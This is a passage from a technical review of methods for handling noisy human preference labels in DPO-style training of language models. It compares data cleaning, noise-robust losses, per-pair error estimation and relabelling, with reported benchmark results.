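On the original data, no alternative loss beat DPO on the first three datasets, and rDPO scored lower than DPO on all four. Even with cleaned data, rDPO scored lower than DPO did with the original data. Cleaning raised the score in 26 of the 28 combinations of an alternative loss and a dataset. In the worse of the two exceptions, the score of CPO, a variant without a reference model, fell from 6.92 to 4.31 on HelpSteer2.

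This favours cleaning, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the six reward models add information from other preference data, whereas a new loss uses only the original labels. rDPO's result also depends on its assumed noise rate. A developer with good reward models can reasonably clean first. For someone without them, perhaps in a specialist field or a less common language, a loss that discounts contradictions is easy to try.

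### Estimating the error in each label

Several recent methods estimate the noise rate separately for each pair instead of using a single rate. This makes changing the loss more like cleaning the data, since a weight of zero removes a pair and a negative weight flips its label.

The labels alone don't determine these error rates, because differences of opinion can produce the same split in the labels as mistakes. To estimate the rates, a method needs either some labels known to be correct or an assumption about where mistakes occur.

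*When Human Preferences Flip* assumes that errors depend on the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. A logistic regression uses these features to predict each pair's flip probability, which replaces $\epsilon$ in UDPO's loss. Training alternates between the regression and the policy. When a pair's estimated flip probability exceeds 50%, its update reverses direction.

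With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B won 68.5% of comparisons against its starting model after training with the method, and 56.1% after DPO. But a logistic model that used the same kinds of feature as the method generated the flips, so the method could easily learn the pattern of errors. Without added flips, the method gave Pythia-1B no advantage over DPO on UltraFeedback (66.9% against 67.0%).

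*RE-PO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is correct and reweights the pairs accordingly, then repeats the process as the model improves. Bayes' rule illustrates the idea. If 20% of labels are wrong overall and the policy's margin on a pair is −3, the chance that the label is correct is

$$\frac{0.8\,\sigma(-3)}{0.8\,\sigma(-3) + 0.2\,\sigma(3)} \approx 17\%$$

The paper reports that its method improves AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Mistral and Llama 3 models by up to 7.0%. It also proves that the method recovers annotators' true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated, but real models aren't. If the policy has learned a mistake, the method will treat the labels that could correct it as unreliable.

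PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, has the same weakness but also allows for ties. It treats each label as partly correct, partly flipped and partly a tie, depending on how the policy's margin on the pair compares with the recent average. The method needs no clean labels. Training starts with ordinary DPO so that the margins are somewhat informative before the method uses them. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test set, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%. RE-PO averaged 49.2% and ROPO 46.7% in the same experiments, so their reported advantages over DPO don't always hold in other set-ups.

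PLC-DPO's weights are a poor estimate of the noise rate. When the researchers flipped 5% of the labels, the method assigned 26.5% of its weight to the "flipped" state. Errors in the original data may explain part of the gap. It also arises because the method compares each pair's margin with the average, so a pair can look suspicious even when the policy agrees with its label.

A different assumption is that a good model's preferences should stay the same when the prompt is reworded. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) translates prompts into Chinese and back, then learns to weight the training pairs so that the model's preferences stay the same. It reports the clearest improvements at medium and high rates of random label flips. However, a model could pass this test with wrong preferences, for example by always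 preferring the longer answer.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of correct labels instead. Their method handles feedback on single responses, such as likes, rather than pairs. It estimates two error rates for each response, $\mu$ for good responses marked as bad and $\nu$ for bad ones marked as good. If the recorded label $r$ is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected label is

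$$\frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

The method adjusts the estimated error rates until the corrected labels match the clean ones on similar prompts and responses. It then trains the reward model with a loss that extends the rDPO loss to unequal error rates. The paper reports more accurate reward models than rival methods produce, and better policies after RLHF. The clean labels can come from expert checks or repeated annotation, but they have to cover the kinds of response on which annotators make mistakes.

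### Keeping only the prompts

A third option is to keep a dataset's prompts and discard its labels, as the 2026 Rufus-Air recipe does. A developer can then generate new responses from the current model and have a reward model or a language model label them. Mistakes in the old labels no longer affect training directly, and the new pairs reflect what the current model writes.

Other experiments indirectly support parts of this approach. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that adding some of the model's own responses can help. In PrefCleanBench, keeping only complex prompts raised the reward score on three of the four datasets, even though this rule doesn't use the labels. Prompts can evidently affect results independently of the labels, so even good new labels would not fix the problem of vague prompts in HelpSteer2.

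Relabelling also makes the data depend on the new labeller's accuracy. A reward model is itself trained on preference labels, and its mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern than those of many separate annotators. If the dataset recorded the preferences of a particular group, such as doctors or speakers of one language, relabelling would replace that group's preferences with the reward model's predictions.
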